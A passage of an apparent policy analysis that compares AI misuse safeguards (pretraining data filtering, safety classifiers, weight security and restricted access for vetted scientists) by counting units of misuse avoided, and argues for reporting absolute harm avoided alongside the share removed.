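Compared with an unprotected model, the filter avoids 50 units of misuse. But a frontier model would normally have classifiers, and when added to those, the filter avoids only 22. It still removes half of the misuse that the classifiers miss, so its share of risk removed looks just as good, but it loses more than twice as much benefit per unit avoided. Developers therefore need to report the amount of harm avoided as well as the share.

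The table assumes that the two safeguards fail independently. They may not, because an attacker skilled enough to get past the classifiers may also have the scientific papers that the filter removed. If such a person could defeat both, the true total would be higher than 22. But filtering could also make the classifiers more effective, as Rathi and Radford suggest.

With both safeguards in place, about two-thirds of the remaining misuse comes from stolen weights. Improving the classifiers further could remove at most 7 units, so the developer should probably work on security next.

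Restricted access can reduce the loss caused by the filter, but it brings back the risk of theft. If the developer offers the filtered model to the public but keeps an unfiltered one for vetted scientists, the total is 37 units (7 + 30), plus any misuse by those scientists. This is only slightly better than the 44 units with classifiers alone.

A developer in this position should ask how much the unfiltered model would add to what the vetted scientists could do with the filtered model and a private collection of papers. If the filtered model with the papers is nearly as good, there is little reason to build the unfiltered one. If it isn't, the developer could train a smaller unfiltered model for the scientists. The smaller model would be less useful to a thief than a full frontier model.
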